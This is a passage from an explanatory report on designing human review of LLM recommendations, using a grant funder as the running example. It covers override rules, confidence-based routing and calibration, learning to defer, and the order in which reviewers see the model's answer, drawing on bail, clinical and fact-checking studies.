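To look for such knowledge more widely, the researchers paired students with nearly identical administrative records. If an adviser's actions were related to the students' later results even within these pairs, the adviser might have been using something the records lacked. Five of 20 types of action passed this test, and they made up 67% of the advisers' actions. Those actions were not necessarily expert, because students who intend to return next term may be more likely to ask for help with a timetable, which would produce the same pattern without any skill from the adviser. Schechtman and colleagues prove that this kind of data cannot establish expertise by itself, and they rely on the advisers' notes to support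 their interpretation.

### What carries over to LLMs

None of these studies involved an LLM, which would leave less room for useful overrides. The bail tool used a short list of facts and ignored the rest of the report, including notes about mental illness. The judges usually decided from that same report before the hearing, so the better ones may have owed much of their advantage to details the tool ignored. An LLM could read those details. For the funder's reviewer, a decisive fact that the LLM lacks will therefore usually come from outside the application, such as a refused permit or a paper retracted last week.

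The reviewer also has more kinds of error to catch when the recommendation comes from an LLM. A points formula can miscount someone's convictions, as the glitch in Allegheny County shows, but it does not write a paragraph about a conviction that never happened, as an LLM can. An LLM can also overlook a sentence on page 14 that answers its main objection. The reviewer has to open the application to find these two kinds of error, but she doesn't have to predict anything, so they are some of the best grounds for an override.

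The tendency to override good advice probably carries over too, since the clinicians in the nephrology trial passed over many of GPT-5's correct suggestions.

### Rules that limit or share the power to override

The simplest rule is that the reviewer always decides. This allows for facts that nobody foresaw, but the bail study gives strong reason not to rely on it alone. Public pressure on the reviewer may not help. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before the vote, judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain, but misconduct hardly changed.

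A recommendation can influence a decision even when the person is free to reject it. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases in which judges received a recommendation with cases in which they did not. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions in marginal cases by 30% to 40%. These results are consistent with the idea that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge, who may find it safer to release someone if she can point to the tool's advice afterward.

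A stricter rule allows overrides only on listed grounds. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, pretrial officers could recommend an override only in specific situations and with a supervisor's approval. They did so in about 8% of cases, nearly always in favour of detention. The funder's list should therefore include reasons to fund as well as reasons to reject. A reviewer may also start with a hunch and then pick the listed ground that fits it best, so she should have to cite the page or document that supports that ground.

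Requiring a second reviewer to approve overrides could make them reduce the funder's errors instead of adding to them. Suppose a colleague reviews the 85 overrides in the opening example and approves 36 of the 40 good ones but only 18 of the 45 bad ones. The funder then makes 82 errors instead of 105. This improvement depends on the colleague's ability to tell good overrides from bad ones. If the colleague approved half of each kind, the overrides would still add more errors than they removed.

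A reviewer might also side with the machine out of habit. *Risk Assessment as Policy*, a study of immigration detention, reports that after a risk tool stopped recommending release, officers disagreed with it slightly more often, and supervisors became more likely to overrule officers' decisions to release people.

The funder could also require stronger evidence for decisions that risk the worse error. Allegheny County does this by requiring a supervisor's approval to close a high-risk report without an investigation, but not to open an investigation. Suppose the funder considers rejecting a good application three times as bad as funding a poor one. With a model that is 90% accurate on both kinds of recommendation, the likelihood ratio needed to override a "reject" falls from 9 to 3, and the ratio needed to override a "fund" rises from 9 to 27. The factor of three is a value judgment, so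 the funder's board should set it, not each reviewer.

Finally, the funder could send every disagreement to a third person, who decides the application afresh instead of approving or refusing an override. This person could see the arguments for both outcomes without knowing which came from the model, which should reduce the tendency to defer to it. At half an hour each, 85 disagreements would take about 43 hours. None of the field studies above tested this arrangement, so the case for it is mainly theoretical. Neither a third person nor a second signature on overrides can catch the 60 wrong recommendations that the reviewer confirmed, because nobody disagreed about those. The funder has to find them by choosing which cases people review and how closely.

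### The case for leaving the decision open

Accountability, as well as accuracy, is a reason to let a person decide. Noti, Donahue and colleagues (2025) note in *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* that people often keep the final say even when an algorithm performs better, because regulations and ethical principles require them to remain accountable. A reviewer can hardly be accountable for a decision she was not allowed to change.

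An argument from rights also supports leaving the grounds for override open. An applicant can reasonably ask the funder to consider her own circumstances, including any that the people who wrote the rules did not foresee. If the list of grounds were closed, a reviewer could recognise that a case is exceptional and still be unable to act on it.

A reviewer may also have reason to override on grounds of values, because a model can accurately predict something other than what the decision is meant to achieve. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the risk score was only one factor in the hotline workers' decisions, so a worker could trust the score and still reasonably depart from it. Bail was unusual because the law gave judges a single objective, which made it fair to assess their decisions by defendants' misconduct alone. A grant funder may value originality, training young scientists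 and supporting neglected regions. If the expert panel that defines the right decision considers only scientific quality, an override in favour of a neglected region would count as an error, even if the funder wanted its reviewers to consider regions.

These are good arguments for letting people depart from the model, but weaker ones for letting each reviewer do so alone and for her own reasons. A funder that wants to support neglected regions can publish that aim and apply it to everyone, whereas a reviewer who acts on private values will treat similar applicants differently. Unrestricted discretion can also let prejudice in, as the weaker judges' emphasis on race suggests. But somebody has to be able to act on an unforeseen reason, so a sensible compromise is to limit what one reviewer can do alone and give wider discretion to a second reviewer and whoever hears appeals.

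### A model override rule for the funder

This rule assumes that the funder's board considers a wrongful rejection the costlier error.

*Grounds.* The reviewer may override a recommendation if she can point to at least one of the following:

1. The recommendation depends on a claim that the application contradicts or does not support, or it overlooks a passage that would probably change the decision.
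2. She knows a fact from outside the application that the model did not have. She can document it, and it would probably change the decision by itself.
3. The recommendation conflicts with the scheme's published eligibility rules, criteria or aims.

A general impression, the applicant's reputation or a bad experience with another grant is not enough to justify overriding a recommendation. If the reviewer doubts a recommendation but cannot establish a reason to override it, she tries to check the doubt. If the doubt remains serious, she refers the application to a second reviewer instead of confirming the recommendation.

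The reviewer may change "reject" to "fund" without a second opinion. A second reviewer decides all referrals and all proposed changes from "fund" to "reject". The second reviewer reads the full application and the arguments for both outcomes, without knowing which came from the model, and may decide for a reason not on the list but must explain it. If overrides put the round over budget, a panel ranks the weakest applications marked "fund". Any reviewer who finds the same error in several applications may hold the letters until a manager has checked the other applications.

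The reviewer writes a short reason for every decision, including confirmations. For an override, she also records the ground and the page or document that supports it. The funder keeps these notes with the model's original recommendation and summary.

In every rejection letter, the funder discloses that it used a model, gives the main reasons for the decision and names a person responsible for it. Applicants have 30 days to appeal by pointing out an error or supplying a relevant fact the funder did not have. Someone who has not worked on the application decides the appeal based on the application itself and the applicant's reply, and may reverse the rejection for any reason they are willing to put in writing.

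## Choosing which cases, and which parts of a case, a person reviews

An override rule only affects the applications that a person reviews. Reviewing all 1,000 would take hundreds of hours and, with an accurate model, could do more harm than good. The funder therefore needs a routing rule that sends the reviewer the applications where her time is most useful.

### A threshold for review

Suppose the model gives a confidence *p* with each recommendation, and this confidence is well calibrated. The reviewer has a catch rate of 40% and a false-override rate of 5%, as before. A wrong decision costs the funder $500 on average, and a review costs $20 in staff time. By the same reasoning as the break-even condition for overrides, a review is worth its cost when

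(0.4 × (1 − *p*) − 0.05 × *p*) × 500 > 20.

The left side equals 200 − 225*p*, so review is worth its cost when *p* is below 0.80. If the recommendation on the arsenic sensor has a confidence of 70%, reviewing it gains the funder an average of $22.50 after the cost of the review. At 90%, the funder loses an average of $22.50 by reviewing it.

A better reviewer should see more applications. With a catch rate of 70%, the threshold rises to 0.88.

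| Model's confidence | Net value of a review, catch rate 40% | Net value of a review, catch rate 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | $45.00 | $105.00 |
| 70% | $22.50 | $67.50 |
| 80% | $0 | $30.00 |
| 90% | −$22.50 | −$7.50 |

Simpler routing rules ignore the reviewer's mistakes. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a paper on content moderation, weighs the cost of a missed error against the cost of a review, but assumes that reviewers catch every wrong answer they see. With the funder's costs, a perfect reviewer would justify a threshold of 0.96. With its actual reviewer, that threshold would lose the funder money on every application scoring between 0.80 and 0.96, and above 0.89 she would add more errors than she removed.

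The threshold also changes if the two kinds of error have different costs. Suppose wrongly rejecting a good application costs $1,500 and funding a poor one costs $500. Reviewing a "reject" can prevent the $1,500 error and risks only the $500 one, so it is worthwhile until the AI's confidence reaches about 93%. Reviewing a "fund" is worthwhile only up to about 65%.

All these thresholds assume that the reviewer catches the same share of errors at every confidence level, which is probably false. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it gave even odds. Reviewers who spend less time on a case will probably catch fewer errors. Errors that the model makes with high confidence may also look more plausible. If the funder's reviewer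 caught only 25% of errors among applications with 70% to 80% confidence, reviewing those applications would no longer be worthwhile.

But routing could also raise her catch rate. If she knows she receives only doubtful applications, she may read them more carefully. So the funder should measure her catch rate at different confidence levels while she works under the routing rule it plans to use.

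### Where the confidence figure comes from

An LLM generates text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and computes a probability for each possible next token. If "fund" has a probability of 0.6 and "reject" 0.2, the funder can ignore the other tokens and calculate a confidence of 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.2), or 75%. Many developers of commercial models do not give customers these probabilities.

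The funder could instead run the same application through the model 20 times and count the answers. If 15 are "fund", the confidence is again 75%. This takes 20 times as much computing. If the model misreads the same line of the budget every time, all 20 answers will agree and be wrong.

The simplest method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, which works with any LLM. But some models' answers contain almost no information. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), small models with 3 to 9 billion parameters gave near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right. GPT-4o's assessments of Agarwal and colleagues' statements were right 67.5% of the time when the researchers asked it for a probability, compared with 73.3% when they used token probabilities.

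Researchers with access to a model's internal workings can also train a *probe*, a small program that predicts errors from the model's internal activity. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested probes on financial questions, assuming that people could review only 20% of the answers. For two open models that tended to be overconfident, using the probe to choose which answers people reviewed caught 7.5 and 12 percentage points more of the errors than using the model's own estimate that its answer was true. A funder that rents a commercial model usually can't train a probe because it lacks access to the model's internal activity.

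### How well calibrated LLMs are

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), Michael, BenShushan and colleagues asked 11 models for their confidence on six sets of questions. The models averaged 88% confidence and 79% accuracy. They tended to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. When the models had to guess a person's age at death to within a year, their average confidence was 34.2%, but their guesses had a 9.6% chance of being right. This is a problem for routing because a model can look well calibrated on average and still be overconfident on the difficult applications that most need a reviewer.

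Newer models vary widely in how well their stated confidence predicts whether they are right. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions and calculated their Brier scores, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Guessing at random among four options and always stating 25% would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103, but five models did worse than random guessing would. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the more recent Google models tested, scored 0.367. The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so it doesn't measure calibration alone.

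A model's confidence can be far too high and still be useful for ranking cases. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open mathematical conjectures and estimate its chance of resolving each one. On the 87 problems in the main analysis, its average estimate was 61.7%, but it resolved only nine (10.3%). Still, when a problem it resolved was compared with one it didn't, the resolved problem had the higher estimate about 71% of the time. Predicting success on an unsolved problem is different from judging a finished recommendation, so the gap between confidence and success may not be as large for grant applications.

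For the funder, overconfidence matters most when it moves an application above the review threshold. Suppose the model gives 90% confidence on 200 applications but is right on only 140 of them. With a threshold of 0.80, the funder reviews none of these and makes 60 wrong decisions instead of the 20 it expected. A reviewer would have caught 24 of the errors and added seven, for a net reduction of 17. That review would have cost $4,000 and saved $8,500, so the funder loses $4,500 by trusting the stated confidence.

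If the confidence figures rank applications well, the funder can correct them using past cases with known answers. It groups the cases by stated confidence and replaces each figure with the share of the group that the model got right. "90%" would then become 70%, and those applications would go to the reviewer. This correction may not work for another grant scheme. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), smaller models passed uncertain cases to a stronger model rather than to a person. With a threshold chosen on other data, they passed on no cases from one test set. The paper recommends choosing the threshold with a few hundred labelled cases from the intended setting.

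Even a few hundred past cases may leave some groups small. If the model stated a confidence near 90% in only 50 of them, and was right in 35 of those, its true accuracy in that group could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 81%. Nearly all of that range is below the 80% threshold, so the funder could still decide to review the group.

### Learning to defer

A confidence threshold treats two applications alike if the model is equally confident about both, even if the reviewer is an expert on only one of them. *Learning to defer* uses past decisions to work out which cases a person would handle better. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, laid the foundations of this approach, and Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, developed a training method with a mathematical guarantee. For the funder, their method would work roughly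 as follows:

1. The funder collects past applications for which it knows both the right decision and the one that its reviewer made.
2. It trains a *classifier*, which makes decisions, together with a *rejector*, which chooses whether the classifier or the reviewer decides each application.
3. During training, each application adds to the total cost if whoever decided it was wrong. The funder can also add a charge for the reviewer's time.
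4. Training adjusts the classifier and the rejector to reduce the total cost. A count of errors is difficult to minimise directly, so Mozannar and Sontag replace it with a smoother function. They prove that, under suitable conditions and with enough data, minimising this function leads to the best rule for the original cost.

If the reviewer's time is not a concern, the best rule sends her every case that she is more likely than the classifier to get right. Suppose the classifier is right on 85% of both field trials and statistics projects, while the reviewer is right on 92% of the field trials and 75% of the statistics projects. She should review only the field trials, but a confidence threshold would treat the two groups alike.

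This method is demanding for a small organisation because it needs many decisions from the same reviewer. The learned rule may also fail if she leaves or the funder changes its model. The funder usually can't retrain a commercial LLM as the classifier, although it could train a rejector on the LLM's outputs. Agarwal and colleagues also object that this line of work ignores how people change their beliefs and effort in response to the cases they receive.

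### Automating the confident cases

Agarwal and colleagues designed their experiment to account for those changes. They first asked 1,501 US adults to judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. Participants could search the web and saw GPT-4o's probability that each statement was true, which the researchers had calibrated. When that probability was between 33% and 69%, people did better than the AI. At 50%, for example, they were right 62% of the time. Outside that range, they would have done better by following the AI.

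The researchers then tested five policies on new participants. In the two that used automation, the AI decided the cases it was confident about and people decided the rest.

| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| People, with one of only three possible AI probabilities | 72.5% |
| AI on confident cases, people alone on the rest | 74.7% |
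| AI on confident cases, people with the AI's probability on the rest | 74.9% |

In the fact-checking experiment, the AI alone would have been right 73.3% of the time, so people added some value, but only when they decided the uncertain cases. Showing them the AI's probability on those cases made no significant difference. The best policy also cut the average human time per statement from about 45 seconds to 20. An earlier radiology experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had a similar result. Its best design gave cases either to people or to the AI, and rarely to people with AI assistance.

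In a 2026 update, the researchers estimated the results of using GPT-5.6 Sol with web access. The model alone was right on 86.4% of statements. The best policy would send people 13.9% of statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, and would be only 0.4 percentage points more accurate than full automation. If people decided every case with the model's help, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. These estimates assume that people would respond to Sol's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's.

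This is good evidence that accuracy alone does not justify sending every case to a person. But the participants were not professionals, the statements were politically neutral, and the researchers had thousands of labelled statements to calibrate the AI. A funder has far fewer known answers. It may also be unable to automate every rejection the AI is confident about, because some could count as solely automated decisions under privacy law.

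### Sending parts of a case to a person

The funder can decide separately which parts of an application a person reviews. *When to Trust the Map* (2026) describes a system that matches software vulnerabilities in cars with possible attack techniques. The system confirms each match automatically, sends it to an analyst or holds it, so it can treat matches for the same vulnerability differently. Similarly, the funder could accept the model's assessment of the sensor team's budget but ask a person to assess the team's evidence.

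Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, worked out how to choose those parts. They divided the review of a scientific paper into ten aspects:

- claims and evidence
- originality
- significance
- experimental design
- clarity
- reproducibility
- related work
- limitations
- ethics and societal impact
- potential for future work

An LLM scores all ten. A person judges a few, and a statistical model combines the LLM's scores with the person's judgments to predict the paper's average reviewer score.

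In its simplest form, their rule calculates the value of asking a person about an aspect as

*b*² × *v*.

Here *v* is the *residual uncertainty*, the variance in the human score that the LLM's scores cannot predict. *b*² is the *predictive relevance*, where *b* measures how much the overall score changes with that unpredicted part. If people's judgments of the evidence have *v* = 0.04 and *b* = 3, asking about the evidence is worth 0.36. If *b* were 0.5, it would be worth 0.01.

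The funder can correct some large disagreements between the LLM and people without consulting anyone. If the LLM scores every paper's clarity 0.2 too high, for example, the funder can subtract 0.2. But if the LLM gives nearly every paper the same score for evidence while people's scores vary widely, its scores lack information that only a person can supply.

Tan and colleagues tested the rule on 3,408 papers submitted in 2019 and 2021 to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. They needed a method like this because the LLMs were poor reviewers by themselves. GPT-5-mini recommended accepting 2,166 of the 2,246 papers the conference rejected. When it predicted the reviewers' score directly, on a scale of 1 to 10, it was off by about 1.87 points on average. A statistical model fitted to its scores on the ten aspects reduced this error to about 0.70 points.

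With human judgments on all ten aspects and no LLM scores, the average error was 0.481. With GPT-5-mini's scores and human judgments on only three aspects, it was 0.475. The results with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash were within 0.013 of full human review. Choosing two or three aspects at random gave errors 0.08 to 0.17 larger.

The three aspects were claims and evidence, originality, and significance, and the rule chose the same three for every paper. For a conference like this one, a fixed list of questions would have worked as well as software that chose different ones for each paper. The funder could try a fixed list too, but it should use its own data to choose the questions, since access to wells may matter more to a field trial than originality.

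A large caveat is that Tan and colleagues had an LLM extract the "human" judgments from old reviews instead of asking reviewers about three aspects. The reviewers who wrote those reviews had also given the scores that the system was trying to predict. To test how much this helped the predictions, the researchers used one reviewer's judgments to predict the average score of the others. Three aspects plus the LLM's scores still achieved 89% to 95% of the improvement from adding all ten human judgments, compared with 94% to 98% in the original test.

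That is reassuring about the statistics, but it doesn't show how well a reviewer who had to consider only three aspects would perform. The original reviewers presumably read the papers with every aspect in mind. Tan and colleagues make no claim about hours saved, because a reviewer may have to read most of a paper to judge its evidence. Predicting old scores also doesn't show that decisions would improve, especially if the old reviewers were biased.

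### Triggers that ignore confidence

The rule never selected ethics for human review at the budgets that Tan and colleagues studied. Fewer than 4% of reviews discussed ethics, so the human scores hardly varied. Rare ethical problems can still be serious, so the researchers recommend that organisations decide in advance which aspects a person must always review. Having a person always review ethics added one question per paper and barely changed the accuracy of the predictions.

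Whole applications can need similar protection. Aalto University's *Human Oversight and Appropriate Automation*, a teaching text on LLM systems, advises designers to consider how serious an error would be, whether the action is reversible, whether it needs judgment or accountability, and whether it affects someone's rights or opportunities. The funder could use these four criteria to send applications to a person regardless of the model's confidence.

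*Irreversible harm.* If a project would release genetically modified mosquitoes, stopping the grant later might not undo the damage. The ordinary reviewer may not be enough for such an application, because when the AI's confidence is above 0.89 she does more harm than good, however serious an error would be. The funder should give the application to a specialist, with more time and probably a second reader.

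*Missing documents.* The model may be confident about an application because it has not seen the ethics approval that should be attached. ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that models often gave low confidence when asked for facts they could not know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day, but a missing attachment is less obvious than a question like that. Ordinary software can compare the files received with a list of required ones, and a person can check any application with a missing file or an unreadable scan.

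*Novelty.* Past cases are weak evidence of the model's accuracy on an application unlike any of them. The funder could have a person review the first 50 applications in a new scheme, or from a country it has not funded before. It should do the same after changing the model or the prompt, even if the applications are familiar.

*Effects on rights.* When a fellowship determines whether someone can keep a job or stay in a country, a person should decide the application, even if she does not improve average accuracy. The applicant may have a legal right to a human decision-maker. Aalto University distinguishes review, which checks quality, from approval, which preserves authority. This reviewer needs to do both, so a quick click to confirm a rejection would not be enough.

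Too many triggers would again leave the reviewer too little time for each case. If they sent her 700 of the 1,000 applications and she had 200 hours, she could spend about 17 minutes on each. The funder would then have to pay for more time or narrow the triggers, because shorter reviews would probably lower the catch rate on which the threshold depends.

### Random checks of the remaining cases

Suppose the threshold and the triggers send 400 applications to people and leave 600 unreviewed. If the funder never checks any of the 600, it won't know whether the model has become overconfident. *Pinocchio* (2026) gives an illustrative calculation for 1,930 financial questions, in which routing leaves 27 wrong answers among those nobody reviews. Those errors could be counted because the questions came from a benchmark with known answers, but the funder has to check some of the 600 applications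 to find the model's errors there.

It should therefore choose some of the 600 at random and review them in full, as Tan and colleagues also recommend. These checks need to be more thorough than ordinary review. If 10% of the 600 recommendations are wrong, a sample of 60 should contain about six errors, but a reviewer who catches 40% of errors would find only two or three of them. Two people could instead decide each sampled application from the original file, with a third settling any disagreement.

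If the checkers find no errors in a sample of 60 applications, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 5%, or about 30 wrong decisions among the 600. The funder can get a better estimate by combining samples from several rounds, if it hasn't changed the model between them. It should also sample extra rejections and extra applications from small colleges, because a small random sample could easily miss a problem that affects only a few applicants.

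## Whether the reviewer judges before or after seeing the machine's answer

The funder has to choose whether the reviewer sees the model's recommendation before or after judging the application herself. The order matters because of *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. If the reviewer sees "fund" first, she may read the arsenic-sensor application looking for reasons to fund it, and excuse a gap that would otherwise have worried her.

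The funder could use any of four sequences:

1. *Recommendation first.* The screen shows "fund" and the model's reasons. The reviewer opens as much of the application as she thinks she needs, then confirms or overrides.
2. *Written view first.* She reads the application without the summary and records a decision, her confidence and her main reason. The software locks this entry, shows her the recommendation, and lets her keep or change her decision.
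3. *Evidence without a verdict.* The model lists passages for and against funding, but the screen shows no recommendation. She weighs the passages and decides.
4. *Alert on disagreement.* She decides from the application alone. The software compares her decision with a hidden recommendation and shows it to her only if the two differ.

### Making the reviewer think before she accepts

Showing the reviewer the machine's recommendation first is usually the quickest sequence. The recommendation may also point her to a passage she would have missed, but she can accept it without looking further.

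*Cognitive forcing* means adding a step that makes a person think before accepting an answer. Doctors used such steps before AI, including checklists and "time-outs" before settling on a diagnosis. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports the founding experiment on forcing steps for AI advice. In it, 199 online workers looked at photographs of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it missed that ingredient and suggested replacing the ingredient with the next most carbohydrates.

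Some participants had no AI. Two designs showed the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately, and one of them also showed a confidence figure when the AI was uncertain. Three other designs each added a forcing step, in which participants had to click to see the suggestion, make their own choice before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it to appear.

| Design | Chose the right ingredient, all meals | Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
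|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | – |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Forcing step | 57% | 27% | 48% |

The forcing steps reduced over-reliance, but on the meals the AI got wrong, people still did much better without it. Accuracy across all meals hardly changed. The averages imply that people with a forcing step did roughly five percentage points worse when the AI was right, which for the funder would mean a higher false-override rate. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that making a choice first works better than the other two designs.

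Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex and trusted and liked them slightly less, although the differences in trust and liking were not statistically significant. People who trusted or liked a system more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong, so a funder should not pick a sequence by asking its reviewers which they prefer.

Buçinca and colleagues also measured *need for cognition*, how much a person enjoys mental effort. When the AI was wrong, forcing steps raised the share of completely correct replacements from 2% to 11% among people high in this trait. Among people low in it, the rise from 3% to 6% was not significant. Both groups improved by a similar amount at the easier task of spotting the right ingredient. For the funder, this suggests that a forcing step may be less effective for reviewers who are less inclined to check.

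### Writing a view first

Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested both orders with an LLM in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. In one of the two workflows mentioned earlier, clinicians saw the model's diagnoses before answering. In the other, they answered first, then pasted their answers into the system and could revise them. The average score was three points higher with the AI first, but the trial was too small to detect a difference of that size reliably. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts most likely to affect a patient, clinicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

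The closest test of having reviewers write down their own view first does not show that it improves average accuracy. One reason may be that the AI did considerably better than clinicians working without it, so anchoring on its answers usually helped. Anchoring would do more harm to a reviewer who is more accurate than the model. Average accuracy also can't show whether answering first helped when the AI was wrong, which is the main reason for doing it.

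In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians who diagnosed before using the AI and physicians who used it as they worked both improved substantially on their unassisted results. The two groups seem to have differed in training, so the study adds little on whether the order matters.

In the trial by Everett and colleagues, cases took an average of 631 seconds with the AI first and 688 with the clinician first, which was not a significant difference either. The funder would probably see a larger difference, because the clinicians had the full case in front of them in both groups, whereas a reviewer who starts with a half-page summary may barely open the application. If writing a view first takes half an hour per application and starting with the summary takes ten minutes, 400 applications take 200 hours with the view first and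 67 with the summary first.

In the trial, the clinicians' answers also anchored the model. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received the clinician's answers and 3% of the time when it had not, even though the prompt told it to complete its own analysis first. A model that repeats the reviewer's mistake cannot correct it. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) found that such influence can help or harm. The funder can avoid this influence by generating every recommendation before the reviewer starts and never sending her notes to the model.

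Committing first can also make a reviewer hold on to a wrong answer. Once she has written "reject" and a reason, she anchors on her own answer and may look for flaws in the recommendation instead of in her note. Buçinca and colleagues cite evidence that unsolicited advice can provoke resistance when it contradicts a person's first idea. This may partly explain why clinicians in the nephrology trial passed over so many correct suggestions, though nobody can tell how many they would have accepted if they had seen the suggestions first.

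Everett's clinicians were more willing to change their minds for the better. After they saw the AI's opinion, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of 146 cases and fell in 12. The funder can encourage this by labelling the first entry "provisional" and requiring as much explanation for keeping a decision as for changing it.

### When the machine's text contains hallucinations

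Writing first may give less protection when the reviewer can copy the model's words into her own answer. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which 34 employees of a large company answered questions about staff benefits and travel, using a reference document and a draft from an older LLM, Flan-T5-XXL. Each person completed eight tasks, and half of the drafts contained hallucinations. The researchers assigned each person one of three forcing steps, which appeared in half of the tasks: writing an answer before seeing the draft, reading the document first, or seeing highlights on the document sentences most similar to the draft.

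Hallucinated drafts reduced the average quality score from 5.77 to 4.34, and the forcing steps did not significantly offset this. People used text from about 13% of the hallucinated drafts, compared with 92% of the accurate ones. Writing their own answer first did not always stop them from using a hallucinated draft. One participant wrote that they did not have the information, then saw the draft and replaced this with an unsupported claim about retirement benefits. Some participants copied a wrong draft and added the right answer after it. One told the customer that they could use a corporate credit card for a personal hotel stay, then correctly told them to book with a personal card.

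A grant reviewer could make the same mistake in her written reasons. She might keep her own sound reason for funding the sensor and add the model's claim about forty prototypes. The funder should therefore require a page reference for any reason she adds after seeing the recommendation.

Some participants complained that writing first was more work than editing a draft. Ashktorab and colleagues also noticed that, in tasks without this step, people assigned to write first used the AI's text more often than people assigned highlighting (61% compared with 42%). They suggest that people were making up for the earlier effort, but the difference was not statistically significant. They advise using forcing steps only when the model's confidence is not high. That is sensible, but a study of 34 people writing answers is weak evidence for a rule about decisions.

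### Evidence for and against, without a verdict

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) would rather remove the recommendation than add steps before the reviewer sees it. He imagines two friends who give advice. Bluster always tells you what the best decision is and defends it, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you propose and gives you evidence for and against it, then does the same for any alternative you raise, but never recommends a decision. Miller wants decision tools to work like Prudence, and he calls this approach *evaluative AI*.

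Suppose the reviewer proposes to reject the sensor application because the team may have no access to wells. The model shows her that the application lacks a permit, which supports her proposal, but includes a letter from two villages offering their wells, which counts against it. She can then ask for the evidence for and against another option, such as funding the team on condition that it obtains a permit.

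Miller bases the proposal on research showing that people make decisions by forming a few hypotheses, looking for evidence that supports or undermines each, and revising them. Someone given a recommendation instead has to work out whether the machine's reasoning is sound. A recommendation also encourages *fixation*, in which a person looks for evidence to support one hypothesis and ignores the others. Miller intends evaluative AI for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where someone has time to explore the options. Reviewing a single grant application fits that description better than reviewing a round of 1,000.

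Tests of the idea have had mixed results. In *Towards the New XAI* (2024), Le, Miller and colleagues found that people made more accurate decisions and relied less on the machine when they saw evidence alone than when they saw recommendations, though under-reliance rose slightly. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found no significant improvement. In that experiment, participants saw evidence only when they asked for it, and they made limited use of it. The funder should therefore show the evidence by default.

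A more recent experiment, *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), looked at the kinds of error people make. It gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. Some had no AI, some saw only evidence from GPT-4, and others saw a recommendation, either alone or with an explanation or a tool for exploring alternatives. The researchers set the AI's accuracy to 70%. The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, but they did differ in how much evidence they needed before saying yes.

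To measure this, Benk and Miller used *signal detection theory*, which separates a person's ability to tell cases apart from her threshold for saying yes. The threshold is

*c* = −½ × [*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)].

For the funder, *H* is the share of good applications that a reviewer funds and *F* is the share of poor ones she funds. *Z* converts each share into a position on the normal curve. Suppose a round has 100 good and 100 poor applications. A reviewer who funds 70 of the good ones and 10 of the poor ones makes 40 errors and has a threshold of 0.38. A colleague who funds 80 of the good ones and 20 of the poor ones also makes 40 errors, but her threshold is 0. The colleague needs less evidence to fund an application, so she rejects fewer good ones and funds more poor ones.

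In the experiment, all three groups that saw recommendations had lower thresholds than the group without AI, and the drop was largest among people who also saw an explanation. The evidence-only group's threshold did not differ significantly from that of the group without AI. People who knew more about the task were better at judging themes, but their thresholds were no different. Benk and Miller conclude that expertise gives no protection, though their participants were members of the public, not professional reviewers.

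A lower threshold for saying yes is not always harmful. People without AI seem to have been very reluctant to say yes, so the recommendations moved those who saw them closer to neutral. A funder that considers wrongful rejections the worse error might welcome a similar shift towards "fund". But it should choose that shift deliberately, and it could not tell from average accuracy that the shift had happened.

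Evidence alone also took longer, at 48.5 seconds per decision compared with 28.9 for a plain recommendation. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) notes that evidence alone demands more mental effort and that people may prefer the ease of a recommendation. The model still chooses the evidence, and it can invent a passage or leave one out. A list with six points for funding and one against comes close to implying an answer without stating it, which *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) describes as the "implicit answer" format.

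### An alert only when the two disagree

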